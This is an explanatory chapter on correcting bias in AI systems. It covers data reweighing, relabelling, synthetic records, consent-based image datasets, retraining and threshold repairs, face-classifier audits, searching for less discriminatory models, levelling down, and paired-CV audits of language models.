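The numerator is the share of examples that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. An example therefore counts for more if its combination of group and label is rarer than expected.

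Suppose the employer trained the invented screener on 10,000 past records with the same make-up as its applicants. Group A makes up 60% of the records, and 46% of all records describe qualified people. If group and label were unrelated, qualified people from A would make up 0.60 × 0.46, or 27.6%, of the records. They actually make up 30%, so each of their records gets a weight of 0.276 ÷ 0.30, or 0.92.

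| Combination | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Records after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, group A | 3,000 | 27.6% | 30% | 0.92 | 2,760 |
| Unqualified, group A | 3,000 | 32.4% | 30% | 1.08 | 3,240 |
| Qualified, group B | 1,600 | 18.4% | 16% | 1.15 | 1,840 |
| Unqualified, group B | 2,400 | 21.6% | 24% | 0.90 | 2,160 |

After weighting, 46% of each group is qualified, and the total is still 10,000. The labels stay the same, but during training, a mistake about a qualified person from B adds more to the loss than a mistake about a qualified person from A.

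If the training software does not accept weights, the developer can instead draw records at random from each combination, with repeats, until the numbers match the last column. Kamiran and Calders also tested a version that copies or drops the most borderline cases first, on the theory that discrimination mostly affects people near the cut-off. In their experiments, this version was among the best at reducing discrimination with little loss of accuracy. However, a model that sees copies of the same few people many times may memorize them.

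Rebalancing the data is not always the strongest repair. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) compared one balancing method with several alternatives on two datasets, with sex as the protected characteristic. The balancing method did about as well as other ways of preparing data, and no better than methods that change the training process or the decision thresholds.

### When the recorded gap is real

Reweighing corrects the data if the gap between the groups comes from how someone recorded it. Kamiran and Calders imagine a hospital survey in which the researcher who covers Eindhoven is quicker than colleagues to record patients as anxious. A model trained on the survey would predict more anxiety in Eindhoven, and reweighing by region would remove the difference the researcher introduced.

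If the gap is real, the same weights distort the data. Suppose the screener's features reveal each applicant's group but contain no other useful information. A model trained on the original records would give everyone in A a 50% chance of being qualified and everyone in B 40%. A model trained on the reweighed records would give everyone 46%. If the original labels were right, that is four points too low for A and six points too high for B. In lending, this kind of error would lead the bank to offer people in B loans they are less likely to repay than the score suggests.

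Even when the gap is an artefact, reweighing corrects only each group's overall rate of qualified people. If half of each group is really qualified, but recruiters wrongly marked 400 qualified people in B as unqualified, the weights would bring both groups to 46%, which is too low, and the 400 people would still be labelled unqualified. The employer would do better to find them and correct their labels. The blind relabelling described in the previous section is also one of the best ways to find out whether a gap is an artefact.

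Kamiran and Calders describe a harder case, in which a bank uses ethnicity to guess whether a borrower's family could help with repayments. The groups may differ on average, but the bank would be judging individuals by their group's average, which they rightly regard as unacceptable. Reweighing would weaken the link between ethnicity and the label, but recording better information about each borrower's finances would address the cause.

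### Correcting labels without checking them

Kamiran and Calders also propose changing labels by formula, a method they call massaging. The number of labels to change in each group is

$$M = \text{gap} \times \frac{n_A \times n_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

For the screener, the number of labels to change in each group is 0.10 × 6,000 × 4,000 ÷ 10,000, or 240. A model ranks everyone by their apparent chance of being qualified. The developer relabels the 240 highest-ranked unqualified people in B as qualified and the 240 lowest-ranked qualified people in A as unqualified. Both groups again end up 46% qualified.

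In their experiments, massaging reduced discrimination with little loss of accuracy. But it changes the labels of 480 people without anyone checking the new labels, and the model that ranks these people was trained on the suspect labels. An employer would struggle to explain to someone in A why their record was changed to "unqualified". It is safer to use the ranking to decide which files human reviewers should read first.

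Newer methods look for label errors more selectively. *From Data to Fair Decisions* (Sulaiman, 2026) describes one that links similar cases in a network to find labels that are probably wrong. It also favors corrections that bring the groups' selection rates closer together. This is reasonable if the groups should have equal rates, but it builds that assumption into the labels, and later tests that use those labels will depend on it too.

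### Adding counterfactual pairs

If a model scores a CV lower when it has a woman's name, the developer can copy each CV, change the name, give both versions the same label and add them to the training data. The model is then less likely to associate the name with the label.

*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) describes using an automated search to find inputs on which a model discriminated, then adding them to the training data and retraining. On average, retraining eliminated discrimination on more than 97% of 1,000 such inputs, and accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed. However, those inputs came from a search for the old model's weaknesses. The retrained model may have different ones, so it needs a fresh search.

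Pairs can also make the data seem fairer than it is, because changing the name leaves other clues to sex in the CV. Changing every clue could produce a CV that no real man would have. If recruiters gave the original CV an unfairly low mark, both CVs in the pair will have that mark.

### Generating synthetic records

When a group is very small, developers sometimes invent records. A common method takes a real person's record, finds similar people in the same group, and blends their features into a new record. This can smooth out gaps in the data, but it cannot supply information that the real records lack. Suppose an employer has records for 40 people from a group, and 16 of them (40%) are qualified. The standard error of that share is about 7.7 percentage points. If the employer generates 4,000 records from those 40, the standard error will appear to be 0.8 points, even though the data still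 describes only 40 real people.

Recent evidence also suggests that synthetic records can worsen bias on characteristics they were not meant to correct. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) examined how correcting for one protected characteristic, such as sex, affected bias on another, such as race. Two methods that generate synthetic data, Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, had noticeably larger side effects than the other methods, which worsened bias on the neglected characteristic by no more than 5%. Some of these other methods were versions of the paper's own, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, it would be unwise to accept synthetic records after checking only the group they were meant to help.

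Synthetic labels can also distort the data, as the model's guesses did in Scarone's lending simulation. These results make synthetic data a poor first choice when an institution could recruit more people or check more labels. They are weaker evidence about synthetic faces or text, where the methods are very different.

### Uniform Bias and how many records to change

An institution that decides to add or remove real records needs to know how many. Scarone, Viola and colleagues, in *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation* (2025), offer a measure called Uniform Bias and a way to calculate the answer from it. For a given group and label, the measure is

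$$\text{Uniform Bias} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of the group with the label}}{\text{share of everyone with the label}}$$

Suppose 600 people apply to a company, 150 of them women, and the company hires 200. If women were hired at the overall rate of one in three, 50 would get jobs. If only 40 do, the Uniform Bias is 1 − 40/50, or 0.2, which means that women received 20% fewer jobs than expected. A negative value means that a group received more than expected. In the screener's training data, the Uniform Bias of the "qualified" label for group B is 1 − 40/46, or 0.13.

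The researchers argue that Uniform Bias is better than the impact ratio, which can be identical for very different datasets. In one of their examples, an employer selects 20% of the 900 people in the protected group and 80% of the 100 others. In another, the selection rates are the same but the group sizes are swapped. The impact ratio is 0.25 both times, while Uniform Bias is 0.23 in the first example and 0.73 in the second.

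Uniform Bias compares a group's selection rate with the overall rate, which includes the group itself. A large group therefore pulls the overall rate towards its own and looks less disadvantaged. In both examples, someone in the protected group is a quarter as likely to be selected as someone in the other group. Uniform Bias helps show how many records are out of line, but an auditor who used it alone could overlook serious discrimination against a majority.

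To repair a dataset, the method adds real records until every group has the same mix of labels as the original dataset. In each group, it keeps the label that is most over-represented and calculates how many records with each other label the group needs:

$$\text{records to add} = \frac{\text{everyone with the other label}}{\text{everyone with the kept label}} \times \text{group members with the kept label} - \text{group members with the other label}$$

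Group B has a larger share of people labelled "unqualified" than the whole dataset, which has 4,600 qualified people and 5,400 unqualified. To match that ratio, B's 2,400 unqualified people require 4,600 ÷ 5,400 × 2,400, or 2,044, qualified people after rounding down. B has 1,600, so the employer must add 444. By the same calculation, it must add 521 unqualified people to group A. Both groups are then 46% qualified, the same share as in the original dataset. The employer could instead add 800 qualified people to B and nobody to A, which would make both groups 50% qualified but also raise the overall share.

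These records are real, but choosing them by label has much the same effect as reweighing, and it raises the same question of whether the original gap was an artefact. For this reason, Scarone and colleagues let experts set a target other than equality. In their analysis of COMPAS scores, women had 30% fewer high-risk scores than expected, which they suggest sociologists might accept as a real difference. The experts' reasons should be recorded, since this option could also be used to excuse discrimination.

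Removing some records can greatly reduce the number of new ones an institution has to find. Scarone gives the example of a rental company that trains a screening model on US census data, in which non-white women had 70% fewer high incomes than expected. Bringing every group within 5% of the target by additions alone would take 4,201 new records. If the company also deleted 1,059 records of high-earning men, it would need only 1,599 new ones, because the deletions lower the overall rate that other groups have to match. But if women in the census did earn less, the repaired data would overstate their incomes. A rental company mainly wants to know who will pay the rent, so payment history might be a better label than income.

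Institutions should also set a minimum number of records for every combination of group and label before they delete anything, even examples that an attribution method has identified as harmful. When Scarone told the software to make the dataset as small as possible, it cut one credit dataset to as few as 24 records, and accuracy collapsed.

Scarone and colleagues trained six types of model on three repaired datasets and found no significant loss of performance, and an improvement on COMPAS. However, these tests were fairly easy, because the "external" records came from the same datasets as the originals and the researchers apparently tested each model on part of the repaired data instead of an untouched sample. They also left for future work how a group's bias in the data relates to the model's performance for that group. In *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (AIhub, 2026),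 an account for general readers, Scarone acknowledges that suitable extra records may not exist.

### Consent and the cost of collection

Developers have often avoided the cost of collecting photographs of people by copying them from the web. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 datasets that researchers had used to test image models for fairness. Most came from the web, directly or through another dataset. Only four mentioned consent from the people pictured, and the creators of seven well-known ones had withdrawn them. Researchers who use such pictures usually have to guess each person's race and gender, so the data may be wrong about the characteristics that a bias audit needs.

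Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and territories. Participants signed consent forms, described their own ancestry, pronouns and age, and received a median of 12 times the local minimum wage. They can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony painted over bystanders and details such as number plates, and had people check every image.

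The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that collecting the images cost about $308,500, and that quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total is about $74 per photograph, excluding the work of 25 Sony researchers, engineers and managers. Few institutions would pay that rate for the millions of images that large models need, but it is affordable for a test set or a small set of corrective examples.

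Sony was careful about consent, but its FHIBE dataset is unbalanced. About 45% of the images come from Africa and only 4% from Europe, and older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented. Sony excluded residents of mainland China and four US states, and participants had to pass an English test. FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, but the median combination has nine images. Since the main participants supplied about six photographs each, nine images may show only two people.

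FHIBE is also of little use to an institution that needs training data, because its terms allow testing but forbid training anything except tools that detect or reduce bias. The terms also forbid using it to evaluate law enforcement tools, so the British police could not have used it to check their face-matching software.

When participants withdraw consent, Sony promises to handle their requests within 30 days and tell users to delete the old version of the dataset, but this does not affect technology that others have already derived from the images. An institution that trains models on people's photographs should record which dataset version each model used and tell participants beforehand whether it will retrain a model if they withdraw.

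### Accepting a dataset

Someone who did not make the data should check them before full retraining, no matter who supplies them. The limits below are suggestions for the invented screener.

| Check | How to do it | Reason to reject or investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator agreement | Have two people label the same sample blind and compare agreement for each group | Agreement is more than five points lower for one group |
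| Combined groups | Count people, not just records, for each combination of groups and label | Any combination has fewer people than the minimum set in advance |
| Realism | Mix synthetic and real records and ask specialists to tell them apart | Specialists can do so easily, or find impossible cases |
| Overlap with test data | Search for the same people, near-copies and synthetic versions of test cases | Any match |
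| New proxies | Repeat the data audit's proxy test on the repaired data | The features predict group better than before |
| Documentation | Ask for sources, dates, consent, labelling rules, known gaps and forbidden uses | Nobody can say where a batch came from |
| Trial run | Train small models on the old and new data and compare them on real, untouched cases | The named disparity does not shrink, or another one grows |

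Annotators' backgrounds can also affect their labels. If women and men disagree about which CVs show "leadership", a high overall rate of agreement may only mean that most annotators were men. FHIBE records who made each annotation and, where annotators agreed to disclose it, their age, pronouns and ancestry, so users can check whether labels differ between groups of annotators.

Checking ID numbers can miss overlap between the training and test sets. Hutiri and Hoag warn that someone who appears in FHIBE both as a main participant and in another person's photograph can have two IDs. A developer who split a similar dataset by ID could therefore put the same face in both sets. Synthetic records can also create overlap, so developers should set the test cases aside before generating any.

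The repair itself often introduces new proxies. Suppose the employer gets its 444 qualified people in B from a recruitment agency that uses its own CV template. The model could learn to associate the template with being qualified and score CVs that use it higher, without getting better at judging other applicants from B. The test in the table might miss this, so the checker should also test whether a model can distinguish the added records from the original ones. If it can, the employer should remove the features that distinguish them or get some records of every group and label from the same agency.

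The trial run can use a tenth of the data, but it should include a third version of the model, trained on the old dataset plus the same number of ordinary records. If that version narrows the gap just as much, the improvement came from having more data, not from the special selection. The developer should train each version several times with different random seeds, because one lucky run can make a useless dataset look good. A small trial can't prove that full retraining will work, but if the gap stays the same in every run, the employer should go back to the data audit before buying the rest.

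## Retraining models that score or classify people

Once a dataset has passed its trial run, the developer must decide how much of the model to change. The options range from training a new model from scratch to keeping the old one and changing its decision threshold. A new threshold can take effect within a day, but it cannot make the model's scores more accurate.

| Repair | What the developer changes | Data it needs | When it is preferable |
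|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining on new data | Every number inside the model | A complete corrected dataset | The label was bad, or useful features or people were missing |
| Retraining the last layer | How a neural network weighs the features it has already learned | A small set, balanced across groups and labels | The network has learned useful features but relies on a misleading one |
| Fairness penalty or constraint | What training tries to minimize | The training data, with each person's group | The labels are sound, and equally accurate models differ in disparity |
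| New thresholds | The score at which the system acts | Scores, true outcomes and groups for a sample of people | The scores are informative for every group, and the repair is urgent |

Full retraining is usually the right response to a bad label, because the label shaped everything the old model learned. It is also the only one of these repairs that can use new features. Its main drawbacks are cost and the risk that the new model will make mistakes the old one did not, so the institution has to repeat every earlier test.

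A neural network that classifies photographs first turns each picture into a long list of numbers that describe features such as shapes and textures. Its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the network relies too heavily on a misleading feature, the developer can freeze the other layers and fit new weights for this one. That takes far less time and data than full retraining, but it cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers never learned.

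A fairness penalty makes the disparity part of what training tries to reduce:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{gap between groups}$$

The developer chooses λ, the weight given to the gap when it is added to the error. Suppose one model has an error of 0.40 and a gap of 0.15, and another has an error of 0.42 and a gap of 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.415 and 0.425, so training favors the first. With λ at 0.3, they are 0.445 and 0.435, so it favors the second. Under a constraint, the developer instead sets a maximum gap and looks for the most accurate model within it. A related method, adversarial training, adds a second model trained to predict each person's group from the first model's internal numbers, while the first is trained to make those predictions fail.

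To change thresholds, the developer tries different cut-offs on a sample of people whose groups and true outcomes it knows, until the results meet the target. Suppose the employer with the invented screener wants to recommend 160 more qualified people from group B, and 40% of those just below the cut-off are qualified. The employer would have to recommend 400 more people from the group, 240 of them unqualified. The screener would then recommend 80% of the qualified people in each group, but 29% of group B's shortlist would be unqualified, up from 20%. Separate thresholds also require the system to know each applicant's group.

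Zhang, Bao and colleagues compared several of these approaches in *Toward Unified Data and Algorithm Fairness via Adversarial Data Augmentation*. In one test, half the object classes appeared mostly in color during training and the other half mostly in gray. Ordinary training gave 89.2% accuracy and a bias of 0.080. Adversarial training was worse on both measures, at 84.1% and 0.099, while the researchers' own method of fine-tuning the finished model reached 93.5% and 0.014.

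Another test, on photographs of faces, compared three methods that change only a model's outputs. The original model's accuracy was only 53%. Two methods brought the bias below the limit of 0.05 but left accuracy at 51% and 53%, little better than guessing. The third raised accuracy to 98% but exceeded the bias limit. Changing outputs gives a model no new information, so the jump to 98% suggests that the original threshold was badly placed. The test is therefore a poor guide to what changing thresholds can do for a model that already works well.

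### New face classifiers after Gender Shades

The Gender Shades audit of 2017 tested commercial services that classify faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used photographs of members of parliament, roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. Gizmodo reported that IBM's service misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and that the service from Face++, a Chinese company, misclassified 34.5%. Both misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8%, according to The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*.

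The auditors sent the three companies their results in December 2017 and publicly named the companies two months later. All three released new versions within about seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and added two companies.

| Vendor | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Gap between worst- and best-served groups, August 2018 |
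|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | about 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | about 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 22.5 points |

No company's errors on lighter-skinned men increased, and overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. But IBM's new version still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

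The companies' statements suggest that they used more diverse training data, but none of them published enough detail to show how much of the improvement came from the data. The case is therefore better evidence that vendors can repair such a gap than that any particular method works. The companies could also have tuned their services to this kind of photograph, since the first paper contained enough information to rebuild the test. IBM rebuilt it and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the results in which its service was at least 99% confident, which leaves out many of the hard cases.

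Public naming probably contributed to the repairs. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier results for comparison, but *Saving Face* (2020) tested Amazon again after the second audit had named it. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.50 percentage points at Amazon and 0.25 at Microsoft, compared with 19.10 at Clarifai, which had not faced the earlier audits. The later test used different photographs, so Amazon's results from the two tests are not directly comparable. Large gaps remained on tasks that the earlier audits had not covered. Companies seem to have repaired what auditors measured, so an institution has good reason to test the exact task for which it uses a model.

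### Improving the worst-served group

Researchers who develop repair methods often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of group and label the model handles worst. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses two standard tests. In Waterbirds, a model must tell waterbirds from land birds, but 95% of the training pictures show the bird against the matching background. The hardest cases are the exceptions, such as a waterbird on land. The other test is the CelebA blond-hair task described earlier, where the exceptions are blond men.

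A high average accuracy can hide complete failure on these exceptions. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men and 9,767 non-blond women. A model that misclassified all the men and none of the women would still be 98% accurate across the two groups. In the tests by Jain and colleagues described earlier, ordinary training produced worst-group accuracies of 57.9% on Waterbirds and 45.9% on CelebA. Three well-known methods are meant to raise worst-group accuracy.

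| Method | How it treats the exceptions | Group labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Counts every picture equally, so rare groups barely affect the result | None |
| Just Train Twice | Trains one model briefly, then trains a second in which the first model's mistakes count many times over | A validation sample, for choosing the settings |
| Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) | Keeps giving more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss | Every training picture |
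| Last-layer retraining | Keeps the learned features and refits the final weights on a balanced set | The balanced set only |

Group DRO replaces the usual goal, a low average loss, with

$$\min_{\text{model}}\ \max_{\text{group}}\ \text{average loss of the group}$$

Suppose waterbirds on land are 1% of the pictures and have an average loss of 0.9. They add only 0.009 to the overall average loss, so learning to recognize them does little to lower the average that ordinary training minimizes. Group DRO instead minimizes the highest group loss, which is the full 0.9 if every other group has a lower loss.

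The choice between the methods depends largely on which labels the institution has. Group DRO suits an institution that knows everyone's group and trusts the labels. Just Train Twice suits one that knows the groups of only a small sample, since it relies on a quickly trained model making most of its mistakes on the exceptions. Both can backfire when labels are wrong. Just Train Twice can count a mislabelled picture as one of the first model's mistakes and then train the second model on it many times. Group DRO can also give too much weight to a group whose outcomes are unpredictable from the available features, because that group's loss may stay the highest however much weight it gets, at the expense of everyone else.

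Last-layer retraining is attractive when the original training took a lot of compute. It works if the network has already learned to recognize the bird itself but gives the background too much weight. Vitry and colleagues provide some evidence that networks do learn the two separately. They broke down a trained network's internal numbers into recurring patterns, called concepts, and calculated what small internal change would correct each of its mistakes. They flagged a concept as suspicious if these changes tended to add it when the network had missed a bird of some type and remove it when the network had wrongly reported one. By suppressing the most suspicious concepts, they raised accuracy on the worst-served group by as much as 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 points on CelebA, without retraining the network or labeling the groups.

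The suspicious concepts matched the background closely on Waterbirds but gender only weakly on CelebA. Hiring data may be even harder, because an applicant's sex is likely to show up in dozens of faint clues instead of one obvious feature like an image background.

### When retraining barely moves the gap

Standard repairs can also achieve almost nothing. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined knowledge-tracing models, which tutoring software uses to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They trained four types of model on 15.9 million answers to math questions from the Eedi dataset and about 167,000 assessments from the Open University.

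They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. To measure disparity, they plotted a curve for each group, showing the share of correct answers the model identifies against the share of incorrect answers it mistakes for correct at every threshold. The area between the two curves, known as ABROCA, is zero if the model ranks both groups' answers equally well.

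On Eedi, the disparity between pupils from poorer families (those eligible for free school meals or similar support) and other pupils was 0.018 for three of the models and 0.023 for the fourth. Reweighing left all four figures unchanged to three decimal places, and adversarial training changed only one, from 0.018 to 0.019. The results were similar for the disparity between men and women at the Open University. In all but one case across the two datasets, the disparity changed by at most 0.0015, which is less than it varied when the researchers retrained the same model on the Open University data with a different random seed.

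In the exception, adversarial training cut the disparity between men and women from 0.019 to 0.004, but the change was not statistically significant, and the model's AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711. Weaker adversarial training avoided that drop in AUC but did not help either.

Adversarial training probably had little information about groups left to remove, since even at full strength the adversary could not guess a student's group better than chance. Reweighing was also poorly suited to the problem, because it removes the association between group and label, whereas these models ranked one group's answers less accurately. Dang and colleagues suspect that some groups have noisier labels or less complete data, which would call for better records.

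This is strong evidence about two repairs on small gaps, but weaker evidence about repairs in general. The researchers did not test separate thresholds, and a larger disparity with a different cause might respond better. Their results also depended on the pass mark used to define success. The Open University models showed a significant difference between men and women at a pass mark of 70 but not at 60, so a developer who changed the pass mark during a repair could make the disparity seem to disappear.

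### Fewer discriminatory cases and the worst case

A repair can also leave a model discriminating against fewer people but treating some of them more arbitrarily. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) took a person's record, kept details such as occupation and education fixed, and tried many combinations of protected characteristics such as race and sex. They then counted how many clearly different scores the model gave. A count of two is enough to show that protected characteristics affect the score, and a count of 20 means they affect it very strongly.

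The researchers retrained 18 neural networks with discriminatory cases added to the training data, then searched the new models for more. They concluded that retrained models had fewer such cases but "often" a higher maximum count. The detailed results support a weaker claim:

| After retraining | Worst case improved | Worst case unchanged | Worst case deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer discriminatory cases (12 models) | 4 | 5 | 3 |
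| More discriminatory cases (6 models) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Only three of the 18 models had fewer discriminatory cases after the repair but a more severe worst case. In one of them, the number of cases fell from about 1,608 to 264 while the highest count rose from six to nine. A third of the models had more discriminatory cases after the repair, which is more troubling.

Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, found the same problem with other ways of generating the cases, including the genetic search described in the previous section. For one income model, retraining on cases from that search raised the number of discriminatory cases from 20,481 to 24,652. For others it cut the number substantially, so a fresh search after retraining is necessary.

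Both studies had more success adding rules to the original model. A decision tree, a simple model made of yes-or-no questions, learns where discrimination occurs, and the system then blocks or changes the original model's decision in those cases or refers them to a person. In the 2025 study, such rules lowered the worst case for all 18 models and the number of cases of discrimination for 17. In the 2026 study, they cut the same income model's cases from 20,481 to 4,235 but also flagged 1,317 cases in which the model had not discriminated. But like the counterfactual pairs discussed earlier, these tests mainly catch models that use protected characteristics directly, not ones that rely on proxies.

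### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants belong to group B, and two screeners each misjudge 20 of the 100. If 15 of the first screener's mistakes and 10 of the second's concern people in B, both are 80% accurate, but the second treats the groups more evenly. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) calls this model multiplicity. It argues that a company's first model is unlikely to have the smallest disparity among equally accurate models, so a company that makes some effort to search will almost certainly find one with a smaller disparity.

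An institution can look for such a model as part of its repair, without waiting for a claimant to prove that one exists. The search could work like this:

1. Fix the disparity measure and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy.
2. Train many models with different random seeds, samples of the data, features, types of model and values of λ.
3. Measure each model's accuracy and disparity on people who were not in the training data.
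4. Among the models that are accurate enough, choose the one with the smallest disparity.
5. Test that model once on a further set of people who played no part in the choice.

Retraining the same type of model on different samples can help. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that, on many datasets, this changed the gap in selection rates much more than it changed accuracy. It also proposes that developers decide in advance how much further improvement would justify another round of training, and stop when the expected gain falls below that amount. If a company is later asked how thoroughly it searched, this rule gives it a better justification than having tried a few models. The datasets were small, so results might differ in a commercial search.

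The search should also look at how the models reach their decisions. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that a comparison of outcomes alone would rate equally because they made identical predictions, although gender influenced one and the other relied on factors such as income and tax history.

A search is unlikely to find the best model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large instance in a practical amount of time. It also found that practical searches sometimes reduced disparity on new data, occasionally without loss of performance. It is therefore reasonable to expect an institution to find a better model, but not to prove that no better one exists.

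The scaling law from Cen and colleagues, a formula that extrapolates from small models to large ones, can also indicate whether a longer search is worthwhile. To test it, they trained small models with 100 values of λ, three times each, and traced the lowest error achieved at each gap.

The formula covers gaps in selection rates but not unequal error rates. The researchers' synthetic data had only 10,000 people and 20 features. They also found that many different sets of values for the formula's seven constants fitted the same results well, and these sets may give different predictions for a much larger model. An institution that uses the formula should therefore report the range of plausible predictions. Even a correct prediction only suggests that a better model exists, and someone would still have to train it.

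### Why a disparity can return

When a search selects the model that scores best, that score is partly due to luck. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that regulators, too, have only finite data to judge whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, and it treats this as a question for a statistical test.

Suppose an employer trains 50 screeners. On average they recommend 80% of the qualified people in group A and 70% in group B, a gap of 10 points, and their true gaps vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The employer measures each screener's gap on a separate sample of 300 qualified people per group, so chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The share of the winner's apparent advantage that will last is roughly

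$$\frac{\text{variance of the true gaps}}{\text{variance of the true gaps} + \text{variance due to chance}} = \frac{2^2}{2^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 0.25$$

The best of the 50 models will typically appear to have a gap of about 1 point, 9 points better than average. Only about a quarter of that advantage is real, so its gap on new applicants will be nearly 8 points. With 3,000 qualified people per group, the best model would appear to have a gap of about 5 points and would really have one of about 6. The larger sample therefore finds a better model, even though the apparent gap is larger. If the employer tests all 50 models on the same people, the models share some of the sampling error, and the best one's advantage will usually be less exaggerated.

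The model an employer chooses needs a final test on people whose data played no part in the choice. If it fails and the employer picks the runner-up instead, that model needs to be tested on another unused sample. Even if a model passes, a disparity can return when different people start to apply, as may have happened at pymetrics.

### Levelling down

A developer who looks only at the gap between groups can close it by harming the group that the model treats better. The invented screener recommends 80% of the qualified people in group A and 70% in group B. If it rejected another 300 qualified people from A, both figures would be 70%, but nobody in B would be better off. Philosophers' levelling-down objection is that it seems wrong to count a change as an improvement when it makes some people worse off and helps nobody.

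Retraining can reduce discrimination by making a model give nearly everyone the same result. In a 2026 study, Akash and colleagues retrained an income model on generated cases. The number of discriminatory cases fell by 47%, but the new model correctly identified almost none of the people with high incomes. It was still 76% accurate because most people in the data earn less. If a bank used such a model to approve loans, it would treat applicants more equally, but only because it would refuse nearly all of them.

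Going back to an older model can have the same effect. Dang and colleagues suggest this as one response to a failed audit, since their most accurate model on Eedi also had the largest disparity. But that model's AUC was about four points higher than the others', while the gap between poorer pupils and the rest was only half a point wider. The new model probably gave poorer pupils better predictions, so switching back would narrow the gap while making predictions worse for them too.

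One reply is that the objection often doesn't apply when places are limited. If the employer can interview only 4,400 people, each place that group A loses can go to someone in group B, so the question is whether the new distribution is fairer. Some of A's advantage may also be undeserved, since the screener recommends 600 unqualified people from A. The objection is much stronger for face recognition or medical diagnosis, where making more mistakes about one person doesn't help anyone else.

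Egalitarians also reply that equality can matter without being the only thing that matters. On this view, levelling down improves a situation in one respect, because nobody is treated as second-class, but can still make it worse overall. This defense of equality is coherent, though it is little help to a developer whose software only minimizes the gap.

In practice, the employer can build the other values into the target. It could require that the share of qualified people recommended rise in group B and fall by no more than one percentage point in group A. It could also minimize the error of the worst-served group, as Group DRO does, because harming the better-served group does not help meet that goal. When the number of places is fixed, a rule that no group may lose would rule out most repairs, so the employer should decide how large a loss it will accept before it sees which model would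 cause it.

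## Retraining language and image models

An employer that finds a bad label in its hiring records can correct the records and retrain its screener. This is rarely practical with a model that writes text or produces images. Its training corpus may contain billions of pages or pictures, and rebuilding the corpus to fix one disparity would cost far too much. The same model also drafts letters, answers medical questions and writes code for other customers, so a change made for hiring can affect all those uses. The employer also usually rents access to the model, while, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out, the developer's own teams can inspect its training data and internals.

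Even a developer with unlimited money would not know exactly which training corpus to build. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image model that should show women in each profession at the rate official statistics report. Matching the share of women in the training images to those statistics is not enough, and no known training method produces the desired result. Most repairs therefore start from a model that has already been trained.

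| Repair | Who can make it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the corpus and train again | The developer | Very expensive, with an unpredictable result |
| Fine-tune on fairness-aligned data | The developer, or a customer whose supplier allows it | Other behavior can change too |
| Edit the model's internal calculations | Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Most commercial developers keep the weights secret |
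| Add instructions to the prompt | Anyone | The instructions may fail when other text in the prompt changes |
| Remove names before the model reads a CV | The customer | Colleges, clubs and writing style still reveal the group |
| Switch models or stop using one | The customer | The new model needs its own audit |

A customer that cannot retrain the model can still measure the disparity, send the evidence to the developer and require a repair before renewing the contract.

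### The same CV under two names

Auditors usually run a paired-prompt audit, in which they send the model many counterfactual pairs and compare the answers. Suppose an employer asks a language model to score CVs from 1 to 10. The auditor takes 300 CVs, removes the names, and makes two copies of each, one with a name common among white Americans and one with a name common among black Americans. Each group needs many names, because a single name also suggests an age and a social class. The auditor then sends every copy to the model with the exact prompt the employer uses, including the job description.

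Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same CV can get a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) also scores the unchanged CVs several times to measure how much their scores vary by chance. If scores for the same CV have a standard deviation of 1 point and the auditor runs each copy ten times, the difference between the average scores of a CV's two copies has a standard error of about 0.45. Across 300 CVs, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.026, so even a gap of 0.1 points would be detectable. This calculation assumes the name has the same effect on every CV. If the effect varies, adding CVs helps more than adding runs.

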